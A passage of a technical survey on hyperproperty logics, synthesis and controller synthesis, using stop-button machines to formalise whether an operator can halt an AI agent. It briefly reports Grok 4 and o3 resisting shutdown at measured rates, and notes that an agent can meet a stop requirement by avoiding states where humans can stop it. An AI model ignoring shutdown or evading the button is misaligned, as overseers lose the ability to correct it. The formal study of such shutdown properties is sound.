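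This construction needs imperfect information. In HyperSL, a strategy's moves depend only on the run in which it is played. In the combined game, a player with perfect information could react in the first copy to events in the second. The translation prevents this by letting each player observe only its own copy. If the original formula uses one strategy in both runs, the translation uses two strategies and requires them to prescribe the same move after the same history.

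Model checking is undecidable for both logics, so the equivalence does not provide an algorithm. Beutner and Finkbeiner hope the equivalence will let researchers transfer decidable cases and tools from one logic to the other. HyperSL has a large decidable fragment that includes HyperATL*. In this fragment, the quantifiers form blocks, and the strategies in each block build just one run. The condition on look-alike histories lies outside the fragment because it uses x in two runs. Some cases with partial information are decidable, such as the verification games in which each player sees everything the previous players see.

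HyperLTL can also describe what the parties know, as opposed to what they can achieve. Beutner and Finkbeiner give a formula for "in some run, one agent knows that another does not know whether ψ holds". Applied to the operator's knowledge of the channel, it becomes

∃π₁. ∀π₂. ∃π₃. ∃π₄. π₁ ≡ₐ π₂ → (π₂ ≡ₒ π₃ ∧ π₂ ≡ₒ π₄ ∧ deliver_π₃ ∧ ¬deliver_π₄)

where ≡ₐ means that two runs look the same to the agent and ≡ₒ that they look the same to the operator. Suppose that on machine K the agent sees everything, while the operator sees only *press* and *halt*. The formula is true with K3 as π₁. Only K3 itself looks like K3 to the agent, but K3 and K4 look the same to the operator. The operator can find out whether the channel works only by pressing the button.

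### An environment that acts by chance

Treating the environment as an opponent is often too pessimistic for ordinary equipment failures. If machine K's channel delivers 99% of signals, an operator will want to know that number. *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám, 2025) introduced HyperSt², the first hyperlogic for games that involve chance. In these games, each state belongs to one player, who picks an action, and the action determines the probability of each possible next state.

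Machine K's agent follows a fixed rule, so the operator is the only player. From the start state, pressing leads to a delivered signal with probability 0.99 and to a dropped one with probability 0.01. The requirement that the operator can stop the agent with probability at least 0.99 is

∀s. ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩_s (init_s → P(F halt_s) ≥ 0.99)

The variable s stands for the state in which a play begins, and *init* is true only in the start state. The formula is true on K, because pressing the button leads to a halt with probability exactly 0.99. If we raised the threshold to 0.995, the formula would be false.

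With a second state variable, we can compare two plays, for example to measure how much difference the button makes:

∀s. ∀s′. ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩_s ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩_s′ ((init_s ∧ init_s′) → P(F halt_s) − P(F halt_s′) ≥ 0.99)

This is true both on K, where the probability of a halt is 0.99 with a press and 0 without one, and on machine H, where the probabilities are 1 and 0.01. If an operator uses the machine once a day and presses on one day of the year, K has a 1% chance of failing to halt on that day. H is certain to halt on that day, but it also halts without a press on an average of 3.64 of the other 364 days.

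The two plays are independent, so HyperSt² draws the channel's condition separately in each. Even if the operator acts identically in both, the probability that the channel's condition is the same in both is only 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. The formula therefore compares probabilities and does not describe what would have happened on a particular day with the channel in the same condition. To hold that condition fixed, the modeller would have to include it in the state in which the plays begin.

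Strategies in HyperSt² can also be random, so the logic can describe differences that a list of runs leaves out. For example, Grok 4 and o3 both appear as machine N in such a list. But if we treat their rates in the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues as fixed probabilities, Grok 4 has a 0.28 chance of halting when instructed to comply, and o3 has a 0.98 chance.

Treating the environment as random and treating it as an opponent can give different results, even when the probability of success is 1. Suppose the operator of machine K may press at every step, and each signal gets through with probability 0.99, independently of the others. An operator who keeps pressing stops the agent within *n* attempts with probability 1 − 0.01ⁿ, and eventually with probability 1. But the channel still drops every signal in some possible run, so the HyperATL* formula ⟨⟨operator, agent⟩⟩π. F halt_π is false.

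How hard HyperSt² is to check depends on which strategies we allow:

- If strategies may be random and have unlimited memory, model checking is undecidable. This is already the case for games with a single player.
- If their memory has a fixed size, the problem is decidable. Each strategy is then a finite list of unknown probabilities, so the formula becomes a statement about real numbers that an algorithm can decide.
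- If strategies are deterministic and have no memory, each one simply picks an action for every state. An algorithm can try all of them and solve a system of linear equations for each combination. This takes exponential time, since a player with two actions in each of 20 states already has over a million strategies. The problem is PSPACE-hard, and it is PSPACE-complete if we fix the number of state variables.

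"Always press" needs no memory, but "press twice, then call a technician" does, because the operator has to count.

On turn-based games without chance, HyperSt² can express everything that HyperATL* can. HyperSt² does not cover simultaneous moves or expected rewards, which Gerlach and colleagues leave for future work. It therefore cannot yet express the parts of shutdown instructability that compare expected utilities.

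### Which assumption to use

The table gives the verdicts on machine K for four of the assumptions, with a delivery probability of 0.99 in the last row.

| Environment | Requirement | Verdict on K | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Some run has a press and a halt | true | The channel delivers in K1 |
| Repeats its inputs | For every run, some run with the same channel condition has a press and a halt | false | K2 and K4 have no witness |
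| Opposes with full knowledge | The operator and the agent can guarantee a press and a halt | false | The channel may drop the signal |
| Acts by chance | The operator can stop the agent with probability at least *p* | true for *p* up to 0.99 | Pressing succeeds 99% of the time |

We can assume the environment cooperates when checking that a newly installed button is connected at all. Repeated inputs suit tests on recorded data and input sources that cannot see what the system is doing. For secrecy, Cassez and colleagues consider fixed inputs adequate when the secret side is trustworthy and would not deliberately send messages out. If that side runs software that somebody could have tampered with, we need to consider strategies. Shutdown instructability also has an environment that reacts, but it fixes the environment's strategy to that of one particular human.

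Modeling partial information matters whenever an operator relies on a dashboard or a remote connection. Otherwise, a proof that the operator can stop the agent may depend on facts the operator never sees.

Whether to model failures as chance or as an opponent's choices depends on what causes them. A failure rate measured under normal conditions is good evidence about wear and noise but none about an attacker who jams the signal just when the operator presses. HyperSt² can model both, with the attacker as a second player and ordinary failures left to chance. If the attacker can block machine K's only channel, the halt probability that the operator can guarantee falls from 0.99 to 0. Adding a second, independent channel of the same quality restores it to 0.99 if the attacker can block only one of them.

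## Building a system from the requirement alone

Every check so far started from a finished system. A designer who has only a requirement needs to know whether it contradicts itself (satisfiability) and, if it doesn't, whether any agent could guarantee it (realizability). No algorithm solves either problem for every for-all-exists formula, although both are solvable for some other quantifier orders.

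### Finding contradictions

*Deciding Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Hahn, 2016) shows how satisfiability depends on the order of the quantifiers. It requires the set of runs to be non-empty, because the empty set satisfies every formula that begins with "for all".

If a formula has only universal quantifiers, we can check whether it is satisfiable by deleting the run variables and testing the LTL formula that remains. This works because if a set of runs satisfies the formula, so does any single run from that set, with every variable standing for that run. For example, ∀π₁. ∀π₂. G b_π₁ ∧ G ¬b_π₂ becomes G b ∧ G ¬b, which is a contradiction. If all the quantifiers are existential, we give each variable its own copy of the facts, so that several runs become one run over more facts. Both cases are PSPACE-complete, like LTL satisfiability.

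For exists-for-all formulas, we can delete every run except those chosen for the existential variables. The universal variables then range over a finite list, so "for all" becomes a long "and". With *n* existential and *m* universal variables there are *n*ᵐ combinations, and the problem is EXPSPACE-complete. It is in PSPACE if we bound the number of universal quantifiers.

This class is useful for comparing two for-all requirements. Requirement A fails to imply requirement B exactly when some set of runs satisfies A but contains runs that violate B, and the claim that such a set exists has the exists-for-all form. For example, a tool can confirm that the version of observational determinism that requires outputs to agree until the inputs first differ implies the version that compares whole runs. Finkbeiner names EAHyper as a tool for such comparisons.

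The argument breaks down when an existential quantifier follows a universal one, because deleting runs may delete witnesses. Such a formula can even require infinitely many runs:

∀π. ∃π′. (¬a_π U (a_π ∧ X G ¬a_π)) ∧ G (a_π ↔ X a_π′)

The first conjunct requires *a* to be true exactly once in every run. The second requires each run to have a witness run in which *a* comes one step later. So a set that contains a run with *a* at step 3 must also contain runs with *a* at steps 4, 5, 6 and so on.

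The formula is satisfiable, but no finite system satisfies it, so a consistent requirement may still be impossible to build. If *a* can come arbitrarily late, the system has paths of every finite length without *a*. It has only finitely many choices at each step, so by König's lemma it also has an infinite path without *a*, which violates the first conjunct.

### An undecidable puzzle with dominoes

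Finkbeiner and Hahn proved that satisfiability is undecidable for for-all-exists formulas by encoding Post's correspondence problem. In this problem, we are given a finite set of domino stones with a word on each half. We must decide whether we can lay some stones in a row, using each as often as we like, so that the upper and lower halves spell the same text. No algorithm can decide this for every set of stones.

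Their example has three stones, written here as upper/lower: stone 1 is a/baa, stone 2 is ab/aa and stone 3 is bba/bb. The row 3, 2, 3, 1 is a solution because the upper and lower halves both spell bbaabbbaa.

In the encoding, each step of a run records one letter from the upper text and one from the lower text, with blanks after a text ends and marks where stones begin. The formula requires the following:

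- Some run contains at least one stone, has the same letter in both texts at every step, and turns blank in both at the same time.
- Every run begins with a stone from the given set or is blank throughout.
- For every run that begins with a stone, there is another run with that first stone removed.

The last requirement needs the for-all-exists order. Removing stone 3 shifts the upper text by three letters and the lower text by two, which a formula can express with a fixed number of X operators. For the solution above, the formula forces this chain of runs:

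| Stones left | Upper text | Lower text |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 3, 1 | bbaabbbaa | bbaabbbaa |
| 2, 3, 1 | abbbaa | aabbbaa |
| 3, 1 | bbaa | bbbaa |
| 1 | a | baa |
| none | blank | blank |

Each run in the chain checks one stone, so together the runs prove that the first run consists of genuine stones. The chain ends because the first run contains finitely many letters. The formula doesn't limit the chain's length, however, so one formula covers solutions of every length. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the stones have a solution, and an algorithm for satisfiability would therefore solve Post's problem. One universal and one existential quantifier are enough because a single run can encode the facts of several witnesses.

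Finkbeiner reports that Fortin and colleagues determined the exact difficulty of HyperLTL satisfiability in 2021, showing that it is Σ¹₁-complete. Σ¹₁ covers questions of the form "is there a set of natural numbers such that …?", where the rest of the question concerns only numbers and membership in that set. The halting problem is much easier because it only concerns whether a single number exists, the step at which a program stops.

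Some for-all-exists classes are decidable. Beutner, Carral and colleagues found several in 2022:

- One universal quantifier with a matching condition G ψ, where ψ compares the runs only at the current step. This class includes noninference.
- Any number of quantifiers, if X is the only temporal operator. This class includes matched stop.
- One universal quantifier with a matching condition that only requires certain things to happen eventually, such as F ψ, where ψ may contain X but no other temporal operator.

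The first two classes are complete for nondeterministic exponential time, and the third is NP-complete. More generally, if the matching condition is a safety property, an algorithm can detect every unsatisfiable formula, but it may run forever on a satisfiable one.

Finkbeiner also describes two incomplete methods. One searches for a finite set of runs that satisfies the formula, gradually increasing the size limit, so it would never finish on the formula with the ever-later *a*. The other works for formulas with a single universal quantifier, starting with all conceivable runs and repeatedly removing those without a witness. On the same formula, the first round removes every run in which *a* does not occur exactly once. Every remaining run has a witness, so the method stops and reports that the formula is satisfiable.

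### What an agent can guarantee

To define realizability, we divide the facts into inputs and outputs. Given inputs w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, a strategy *f* produces a run consisting of w₀ with the output *f*(ε), then w₁ with *f*(w₀), then w₂ with *f*(w₀w₁), and so on, where ε is the empty sequence. A formula is realizable if the runs of some strategy satisfy it.

The quantifiers range over the branches of the strategy's tree, so a witness run is the same agent's response to different inputs. Because a strategy is deterministic, any randomness must also be an input. To build the one-time pad, for example, we would treat its hidden random bit as an input.

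Realizability settles a question left open by the stop-button machines. None of K, N and H both halts after every press and keeps working when nobody presses. Could a better agent do both? If the agent can see *press* directly, the answer is yes. It halts at step 1 exactly when the operator pressed at step 0. But this strategy bypasses the channel. If a dropped signal leaves the agent knowing nothing about the button, we need a further condition:

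∀π. ∀π′. (¬deliver_π ∧ ¬deliver_π′) → X (halt_π ↔ halt_π′)

Now no strategy succeeds. The tree has a run with a press and a run without one, both with a dropping channel. The agent must halt in the first and work in the second, but the new condition requires it to do the same in both. Machines K and H each violate one of the two requirements, and so must any other agent that depends on a single lossy channel.

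Finkbeiner and colleagues determined which quantifier orders allow an algorithm to decide realizability:

| Quantifiers | Realizability |
|---|---|
| Only existential | decidable, PSPACE-complete |
| One universal (LTL) | decidable in doubly exponential time |
| Existential, then one universal | decidable in triply exponential time |
| Several universal, linear fragment | decidable |
| Several universal, in general | undecidable |
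| Existential, then two or more universal | undecidable |
| One universal, then one existential | undecidable |

If all the quantifiers are existential, the question reduces to satisfiability. We look for runs that satisfy the formula and whose outputs agree for as long as their past inputs do. A strategy can then follow whichever of these runs matches the inputs so far, and once none matches, it can do anything.

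When a requirement has a single universal quantifier after its existential ones, we can imagine two processes. The first receives no inputs and writes out the existential runs step by step. The second is the agent. Whenever it receives the inputs of one of those runs, it must produce the outputs that the first process wrote for that run. Synthesis is decidable in this case because the agent has all the information that the first process has.

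### Two processes that cannot see each other's inputs

Synthesis becomes undecidable for universal formulas because they can split an agent into separate parts. To say that output *c* depends only on input *a*, we require any two runs to agree on *c* up to and including the first step at which they differ on *a*. If we also require output *d* to depend only on input *b*, any solution consists of two processes, each with an input that the other can't see. This arrangement is called an information fork. For example, one process could be an agent with a camera and the other a watchdog with its own sensor.

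Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm can decide LTL synthesis for such a pair of processes. Their proof makes the processes simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Each process must print the machine's next configuration whenever it receives a request. If both have received the same number of requests, their printouts must match. If one is a request ahead, it must print the successor of the configuration the other prints. Neither process can observe how many requests the other has received, so the only strategy guaranteed to meet these requirements is to print the true computation. If the specification also requires the machine to halt eventually, the processes can satisfy it exactly when the machine halts.

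Without a fork, we can order the processes so that each one sees all the inputs of the previous one. Synthesis is then decidable. The linear fragment in the table consists of the universal formulas that describe such an arrangement.

### Domino stones on a strategy tree

The proof for for-all-exists formulas uses Post's problem again, but the chain of runs must now fit on a tree that contains a branch for every input sequence. *Realizing ω-regular Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) describes such a tree for a closely related proof. The tree has a single input bit, and the runs that matter are those in which the bit is 0 for the first *n* steps and 1 forever after.

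The run with *n* = 0 contains the whole solution, the run with *n* = 1 omits the first stone, the run with *n* = 2 omits the first two, and so on until only blanks remain. Each text starts at step *n* because the run shares its earlier steps with the later runs in the chain. For every run of this kind, the formula requires a witness whose input switches to 1 one step later and whose text is the same except that its first stone is removed. It places no conditions on the other branches. A strategy therefore exists exactly when the stones have a solution.

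This rules out an algorithm that always gives an answer, but a program can still find every finite-state solution. HyperLTL model checking is decidable, so the program can list all finite state machines in order of size and check each one. If no finite machine meets the requirement, it searches forever. (The problem changes when the designer starts from a finite system and may only remove transitions.)

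### Bounded synthesis

Bounded synthesis uses a constraint solver instead of this blind listing. Finkbeiner and colleagues developed a version for universal HyperLTL formulas and implemented it in BoSyHyper. For a chosen number of states, the solver treats the machine's transitions and outputs as unknowns. It combines several copies of the machine with an automaton for the body of the formula and requires that no path through the combination visit a rejecting state infinitely often.

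To ensure this, the solver assigns a number to every reachable combination of states. The numbers may never decrease along a path, and they must increase on entering a rejecting state. No loop can therefore pass through a rejecting state, because its number would have to be greater than itself. If the solver finds suitable numbers, the machine is correct. Otherwise, the user allows more states and tries again.

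One example is a system that stores a decision and later publishes it. An ordinary LTL specification describes when the decision must become public, but doesn't forbid revealing it earlier. The LTL synthesis tool BoSy produced a machine that changed the public result as soon as somebody made a decision. When the specification also required any two runs to show the same public result until a publish command occurs in one of them, the new machine stored the decision internally and revealed it only after such a command. A synthesis tool guarantees only what the specification requires, so whoever writes the specification must include the comparisons between runs that a human programmer might take for granted.

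Failing to find a small machine doesn't prove that there is no larger one, so BoSyHyper also searches for counterexamples. Sometimes a fixed set of input sequences is enough to show that no machine can meet the requirement. For example, the formula ∀π. ∀π′. F (i_π ↔ i_π′), where *i* is an input, fails when *i* is always true on one trace and always false on the other, whatever the agent outputs.

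Other counterexamples must choose inputs in response to the system's outputs. The formula ∀π. F (i_π ↔ o_π) requires the output to equal the input at some step. For any finite list of input sequences, some strategy succeeds on all of them, but an environment that always sets the input to the opposite of the current output defeats every strategy. BoSyHyper therefore looks for an environment that plays several runs at once and chooses inputs after seeing the outputs. This environment wins if some of the runs violate the formula, or if no single strategy could have produced all the outputs.

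The table shows some of the results. Most tasks were timed twice, once for machines whose outputs can react to an input in the same step and once for machines that react a step later. The last column gives the faster time.

| Task | Result | States | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give two clients turns at a shared resource | built | 2 | 1.3 |
| The same, treating both clients symmetrically | impossible | – | 1.9 |
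| The same, with an extra input to break ties | built | 3 | 1.6 |
| Send one bit over two wires, one possibly faulty | impossible | – | 54.9 |
| Send one bit over three wires, one possibly faulty | built | 1 | 1.7 |
| Dining cryptographers | built | 1 | 82.4 |

Under the symmetry requirement, if the clients swap their requests, they must also swap their grants. If both clients always make requests at the same moments, swapping the requests changes nothing, so both must receive grants at the same moments. But they are not allowed to use the resource at the same time, so neither ever gets it. Adding an input that breaks ties solves this problem. With unrequested grants also banned, the tool took 5.2 seconds to build a five-state machine that reacts immediately, but 1,802.7 seconds to build a nine-state one that reacts a step later.

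In the dining cryptographers problem, three cryptographers want to know whether one of them or the US National Security Agency (NSA) paid for their dinner. If a cryptographer paid, nobody else may learn which one. Each pair shares a secret random bit. In a well-known solution, each cryptographer announces the xor of the two bits they share, but one who paid announces the opposite. Each shared bit appears in two announcements and cancels out, so the xor of all three announcements is 1 exactly when a cryptographer paid.

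The secrecy requirement naturally has a for-all-exists form. For every run in which Alice paid, there should be a run with the same announcements in which Bob paid. Specifying which second run serves as the witness turns this into a for-all formula. If Alice paid in one run and Bob in the other, and the runs otherwise differ only in the secret bit that Alice and Bob share, the announcements must be the same. We don't have to prove that the second run exists, because a strategy tree contains every combination of inputs.

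The same trick works for other for-all-exists requirements whenever we can say which inputs the witness should have. For matched stop, the formula becomes

∀π. ∀π′. ((deliver_π ↔ deliver_π′) ∧ press_π′) → X halt_π′

This implication is safe with a universal quantifier, although it was almost useless with an existential one. However, the formula may be stricter than the original because it applies to every run that fits the description of the witness.

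BoSyHyper accepts only universal formulas. Later versions of BoSy also handle existential quantifiers by searching for a second strategy of bounded size that builds the witness run, as in the verification game of Coenen and colleagues. If the search fails, a solution may still exist with a larger machine or a witness that depends on the future.

*Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (2025) applies a similar search to exists-for-all requirements on systems with continuous signals. The planner chooses complete input sequences of a fixed length for the existential runs and then looks for inputs to the universal runs that break the requirement. It adds each counterexample to a list and makes a new plan that meets the requirement for every counterexample on the list, repeating until it finds no more.

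### Deadlines shared by all runs

HyperQPTL extends HyperLTL with quantifiers over the values of a new fact, which takes the same values in every run. It can express promptness, which HyperLTL cannot:

∃b. ∀π. F b ∧ (¬b U e_π)

The first step at which *b* is true serves as a deadline, and the event *e* must happen at or before that step in every run. Without a shared deadline, each run in an infinite set could take longer to reach *e* than the one before.

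Finkbeiner and colleagues (2021) show that realizability is decidable for all HyperQPTL formulas with no universal quantifier over runs, and for some formulas with one, including the promptness formula. It becomes undecidable if the prefix has the form ∀q. ∃p. ∀π, where q and p stand for new facts, even though satisfiability remains decidable for such formulas. This is because a formula can use q and p to encode two complete runs, and ∀π to require that both belong to the strategy, which gives it the power of a for-all-exists formula over runs. Even the decidable cases have non-elementary complexity.

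An extended version of BoSy builds arbiters that share a resource among several clients and respond promptly to one of them. A new fact *q* switches between true and false infinitely often, and the arbiter must answer that client's requests before *q* has switched more than twice. The tool also limits the size of the machine that generates *q*, because otherwise *q* could switch more and more slowly and the client's waiting time could grow without bound. The machine needs at least two states to switch *q*, and with exactly two it has to switch at every step. With two states for *q*, the tool built an arbiter for two clients in under a second and for three clients in 9.5 seconds, but it timed out with four.

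### One strategy in several runs

Hyper Strategy Logic (HyperSL) can express synthesis as a model checking problem, because it can use one strategy in several runs. Take a game in which the agent chooses the outputs and the environment chooses the inputs. The for-all formula ∀π. ∀π′. ψ is realizable exactly when this game satisfies

∃x. ∀y. ∀y′. ψ [π : (x, y), π′ : (x, y′)]

The agent follows strategy x in both runs, while the environment follows y in one and y′ in the other. Replacing ∀y′ with ∃y′ gives the for-all-exists version, in which the witness run is the same agent's response to a different environment.

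Defining an equilibrium also requires using the same strategies in several runs. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. To check this, we compare the run in which everyone follows the equilibrium with the runs in which one player deviates and the others keep their strategies. Older strategy logics can do this when each player either reaches a goal or doesn't. *Hyper Strategy Logic* can also count reaching the goal sooner as a gain.

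Since the realizability of for-all formulas is undecidable, so is model checking for HyperSL. Banning repeated strategies would not help. Consider

∃x. ∃x′. ∀y. ∀y′. ψ′ [π : (x, y), π′ : (x′, y′)]

Each strategy now appears in only one run. But ψ′ can combine ψ with the requirement that the outputs of the two runs agree for as long as their past inputs do. As y and y′ range over all environments, this forces x and x′ to respond identically to every input sequence, so they are effectively the same strategy. This works because the formula quantifies over both agent strategies before it quantifies over any environment.

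The decidable fragment, HyperSL[SPE], rules out this order because each block of quantifiers has to build its own run. It allows the order ∃x. ∀y. ∃x′. ∀y′, where x and y build π, and then x′ and y′ build π′. But π is already complete when x′ is chosen, and the formula can no longer refer to what x would have done on other inputs, so it can't require x′ to be the same strategy as x.

The model checker can therefore work as it does for HyperATL*, with an alternating automaton that simulates each block's run and chooses the players' moves step by step. This gives the right answer because the games are determined in the strong sense that a player can choose each move using only the current position and the moves that earlier strategies in the block have just made.

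Like a strategic quantifier in HyperATL*, each block can add two exponentials to the running time. The tool HyMASMC was used to check whether a robot could always reach its goal by a shortest path despite an adversary, provided that chance events favored the robot. Random problems took 14.2 seconds on average with 40 states and 104.6 seconds with 110. At 120 states, the tool exceeded its two-minute limit.

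HyperATL* lies inside this fragment because each quantifier ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π becomes a block that chooses strategies for the coalition, then strategies for everyone else, and uses them only to build π. Two quantifiers can therefore give the same player conflicting strategies, as in this formula, which is true on machine N:

⟨⟨agent⟩⟩π. ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩π′. (press_π → X halt_π) ∧ (press_π′ → X ¬halt_π′)

The agent can use one strategy to halt after a press in the first run, π, and another to ignore the press in the second run, π′. But no single strategy can satisfy the same condition for every pair of its runs, because π and π′ may be the same run, and the agent would then have to both halt and keep working after the press.

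## Restricting a given system with a controller

Engineers often already have a system and only want to forbid some of its behaviour. This is easier than building a system from the requirement alone, which is undecidable for for-all-exists formulas. In *Controller Synthesis for Hyperproperties*, Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner (2020) prove that the problem of restricting a given system is decidable for every HyperLTL formula.

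Controller synthesis starts from a plant, a finite system with two kinds of transitions. A controller may remove controllable transitions, but it must keep uncontrollable ones, which represent the moves of users, attackers or equipment. The states, the initial state and the labels stay the same. Every state must also keep at least one outgoing transition, so the controller can't meet a requirement by creating a dead end. The controller synthesis problem is to decide whether some choice of removals makes the plant satisfy a given formula.

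The problem is decidable because a plant with *m* controllable transitions has at most 2ᵐ restricted versions. Each one is a finite system, so a model checker can test it.

The controller can remove transitions but cannot add memory. Suppose a scheduler repeatedly returns to an idle state, from which it can serve client A or client B, and both clients must get a turn infinitely often. If we keep both transitions, some run serves A forever. If we remove one, that client never gets a turn. A controller with a record of the last client served could alternate, but this plant has no state to store that record. The modeller can fix this by splitting the idle state into "idle after A" and "idle after B", then removing one transition from each. The answer "no controller exists" therefore applies only to the given set of states. In a tree-shaped plant, each state already determines everything that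 happened before it, so more memory would not help.

### Machine N as a plant

To turn machine N into a plant, we add a blank state in front of its two starting states. This shifts every step by one, so the formulas must shift by one too. The operator decides whether to press, so the transitions out of the blank state are uncontrollable. After a press, the transitions to the halted state and the working state are controllable. A controller can't remove both, which leaves three candidates.

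| Removed after a press | Runs left | Matched stop | Guaranteed stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | N1, N2, N3 | true | false |
| The transition to "working" | N1, N3 | true | true |
| The transition to "halted" | N2, N3 | false | false |

Matched stop requires that for every run there is a run with the same channel condition in which a press occurs and the agent halts. N already satisfies it, since N1 is a witness for all three runs. A synthesis tool may therefore return N unchanged, including the branch in which the agent ignores the press. Matched stop prevents the controller from removing N1, but it doesn't restrict the other runs. Guaranteed stop, which requires a halt after every press, forces the controller to remove N2.

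The division into controllable and uncontrollable transitions matters as much as the formula. If the modeller marked the press as controllable, the controller could satisfy guaranteed stop vacuously by removing the press, just as an agent can by avoiding the states where a human can stop it.

Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner describe the uncontrollable transitions as an adversary. But the witness run in a for-all-exists formula can also use these transitions, so the adversary's moves sometimes help satisfy the formula. For example, N1 is a witness only because the operator presses in it.

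### Losing witness runs

Removing transitions, like refinement, never breaks a universal formula, but it can break a for-all-exists formula by deleting a witness run. A designer therefore can't just forbid anything that looks suspicious. For example, if the one-time pad's choice of hidden bit is controllable and its secret is uncontrollable, the only controller that enforces generalized noninterference (GNI) removes nothing.

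Two safe controllers can also become unsafe when combined. Suppose a variant of the pad has three hidden settings. Setting 0 copies the secret bit to the output, while settings 1 and 2 both output its opposite. One controller forbids setting 1 and another forbids setting 2. Each satisfies GNI, because the output can still be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. But together they leave only setting 0, and the output reveals the secret. By contrast, any two controllers that satisfy a universal formula can be combined, unless the combination leaves some state without a transition.

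A controller also cannot supply a missing witness, since removing transitions never creates new runs. It can only delete the run that lacks one, and this may leave another run without a witness. Take machine K and the formula

∀π. ∃π′. (press_π ↔ ¬press_π′) ∧ (deliver_π ↔ deliver_π′) ∧ (press_π → X halt_π)

which requires the agent to halt after every press, and requires every run to have a counterpart with the same channel condition and the opposite choice by the operator. Suppose an engineer can rule out the dropped signals, so that the transitions leading to K2 and K4 are controllable. K2 has to go because the agent ignores the press. But K2 was the only witness for K4, so K4 has to go as well, although nothing goes wrong in it. K1 and K3 remain, and each is the other's witness. If K4 were uncontrollable, no controller would exist.

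Control engineers know this difficulty from work on opacity. A system is opaque if every run that reaches a secret state looks to an intruder like a run that does not. The controller, called a supervisor, disables events to make the system opaque. *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control using Non-deterministic Supervisors* (2020) points out that the supervisor's design may become public. An intruder who knows the design can disregard any run that the supervisor prevents, so only the remaining runs count as witnesses. The same assumption is built into HyperLTL, since its quantifiers range over the runs of the restricted plant.

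*Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (2026) contrasts this with an intruder who is unaware of the supervisor and still reasons about the original system. Deleted runs then still work as decoys, and the problem is simpler. According to the paper, the general problem for the informed intruder has remained open for almost 20 years. This doesn't contradict Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner's result, because a supervisor here may base each decision on everything it has observed so far, so there are infinitely many candidates.

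Ideally, a supervisor disables as little as possible, but there may be no single least restrictive solution. *Optimal Synthesis of Opacity-Enforcing Supervisors for Qualitative and Quantitative Specifications* (2021) gives an example with two valid controlled behaviours whose union is not feasible, because the supervisor would have to disable an event at the start for one and enable it for the other. A largest solution exists in some cases. *Using Subobservers to Synthesize Opacity-Enforcing Supervisors* (2021) lists one result for supervisors that observe every event and another for supervisors that observe exactly what the adversary observes.

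### How hard it is to find a controller

The table gives Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner's results for a fixed formula as the plant grows. Each problem is complete for its class, as in the model-checking table.

| Quantifiers | Tree | Acyclic | Any finite plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ∃ | L | NL | NL |
| Two or more ∀ | NP | NP | NP |
| One ∀, then ∃ | P | Σ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
| Two or more ∀, then ∃ | NP | Σ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
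| *k* alternations, ∀ first, *k* at least 2 | NP | level *k* + 1 of the polynomial hierarchy | (*k* − 1)-fold EXPSPACE |

P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, although finding one may take much longer.

With only existential quantifiers, removing transitions cannot help, so the question is whether the plant already satisfies the formula.

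For one universal quantifier followed by existential ones, a simple procedure works on trees. It starts with every branch marked and repeatedly unmarks any branch that has no witness among the marked ones, until nothing changes, just as we deleted first K2 and then K4. If deleting a branch requires removing an uncontrollable transition, there is no controller. Each round removes at least one mark, so there are at most as many rounds as branches.

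The procedure never has to restore a run it has deleted. If two sets of runs both satisfy such a formula, so does their union, because each run's witness is still in the union. There is therefore a largest solution, and the procedure deletes only runs outside it.

With two universal quantifiers, the union of two sets of runs that each satisfy the requirement may violate it. In a pad whose hidden bit is fixed at 0, run P1 alone satisfies GNI, and so does P2 alone. The set containing both violates it, because GNI also requires the run P3 as a witness for the pair. The algorithm may therefore have to choose between conflicting branches, which makes the problem NP-complete even on trees.

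The proof of NP-hardness needs only two universal quantifiers. It encodes 3-SAT, the problem of finding truth values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₄". An uncontrollable transition leads to each clause, and three controllable branches follow, one for each way of making the clause true. The controller must keep at least one branch per clause to avoid a dead end, and the formula forbids any two remaining branches from giving a variable opposite values. A controller exists exactly when all the clauses can be true together. So on trees, a formula with two universal quantifiers can be harder to enforce than one with a universal and an existential quantifier.

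On acyclic plants, the usual order of difficulty holds, with for-all-exists formulas above universal ones. The for-all-exists problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which covers questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every response, a fast check succeeds?" Here the choice is a controller, the response is a run of the restricted plant, and the check looks for a witness. A universal formula doesn't need the "for every response" step, because an algorithm can check all combinations of runs in polynomial time.

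On general plants, model checking a for-all-exists formula is PSPACE-complete, and so is controller synthesis. Synthesis needs little extra memory because the controllers can be tried one after another. It is at least as hard as model checking because the two problems are the same when every transition is uncontrollable.

These are results about worst cases. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner leave efficient algorithms for future work.

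### A third party that acts on messages it never received

The main example is a protocol for exchanging a message so that neither side can later deny having taken part. The sender A should end up with evidence of receipt (NRR), and the recipient B with evidence of origin (NRO). A trusted third party T passes things between them. The protocol is effective if the message and both pieces of evidence can all arrive. It is fair if neither side can obtain its evidence without the other obtaining theirs.

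The plant is a tree in which A, T and B take turns for a fixed number of rounds. A has five possible actions, T has four and B has three, and each may do nothing. Only T's transitions are controllable, so the synthesis problem is to find a suitable third party. The formula is

∃π. ∀π′. F m_π ∧ F NRR_π ∧ F NRO_π
∧ (G same_A → (F NRR_π′ ↔ F NRO_π′))
∧ (G same_B → (F NRR_π′ ↔ F NRO_π′))

where m, NRR and NRO mean that the message or evidence has arrived, and same_A and same_B mean that A or B takes the same action in π and π′. The run π is a successful exchange. If one side acts as in π while the other does whatever it likes, either both pieces of evidence arrive or neither does.

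Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner compare three versions of T:

| Step | Correct | Incorrect | Strange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wait until A sends T the message | Wait until A sends T the message | Wait until A sends B the message |
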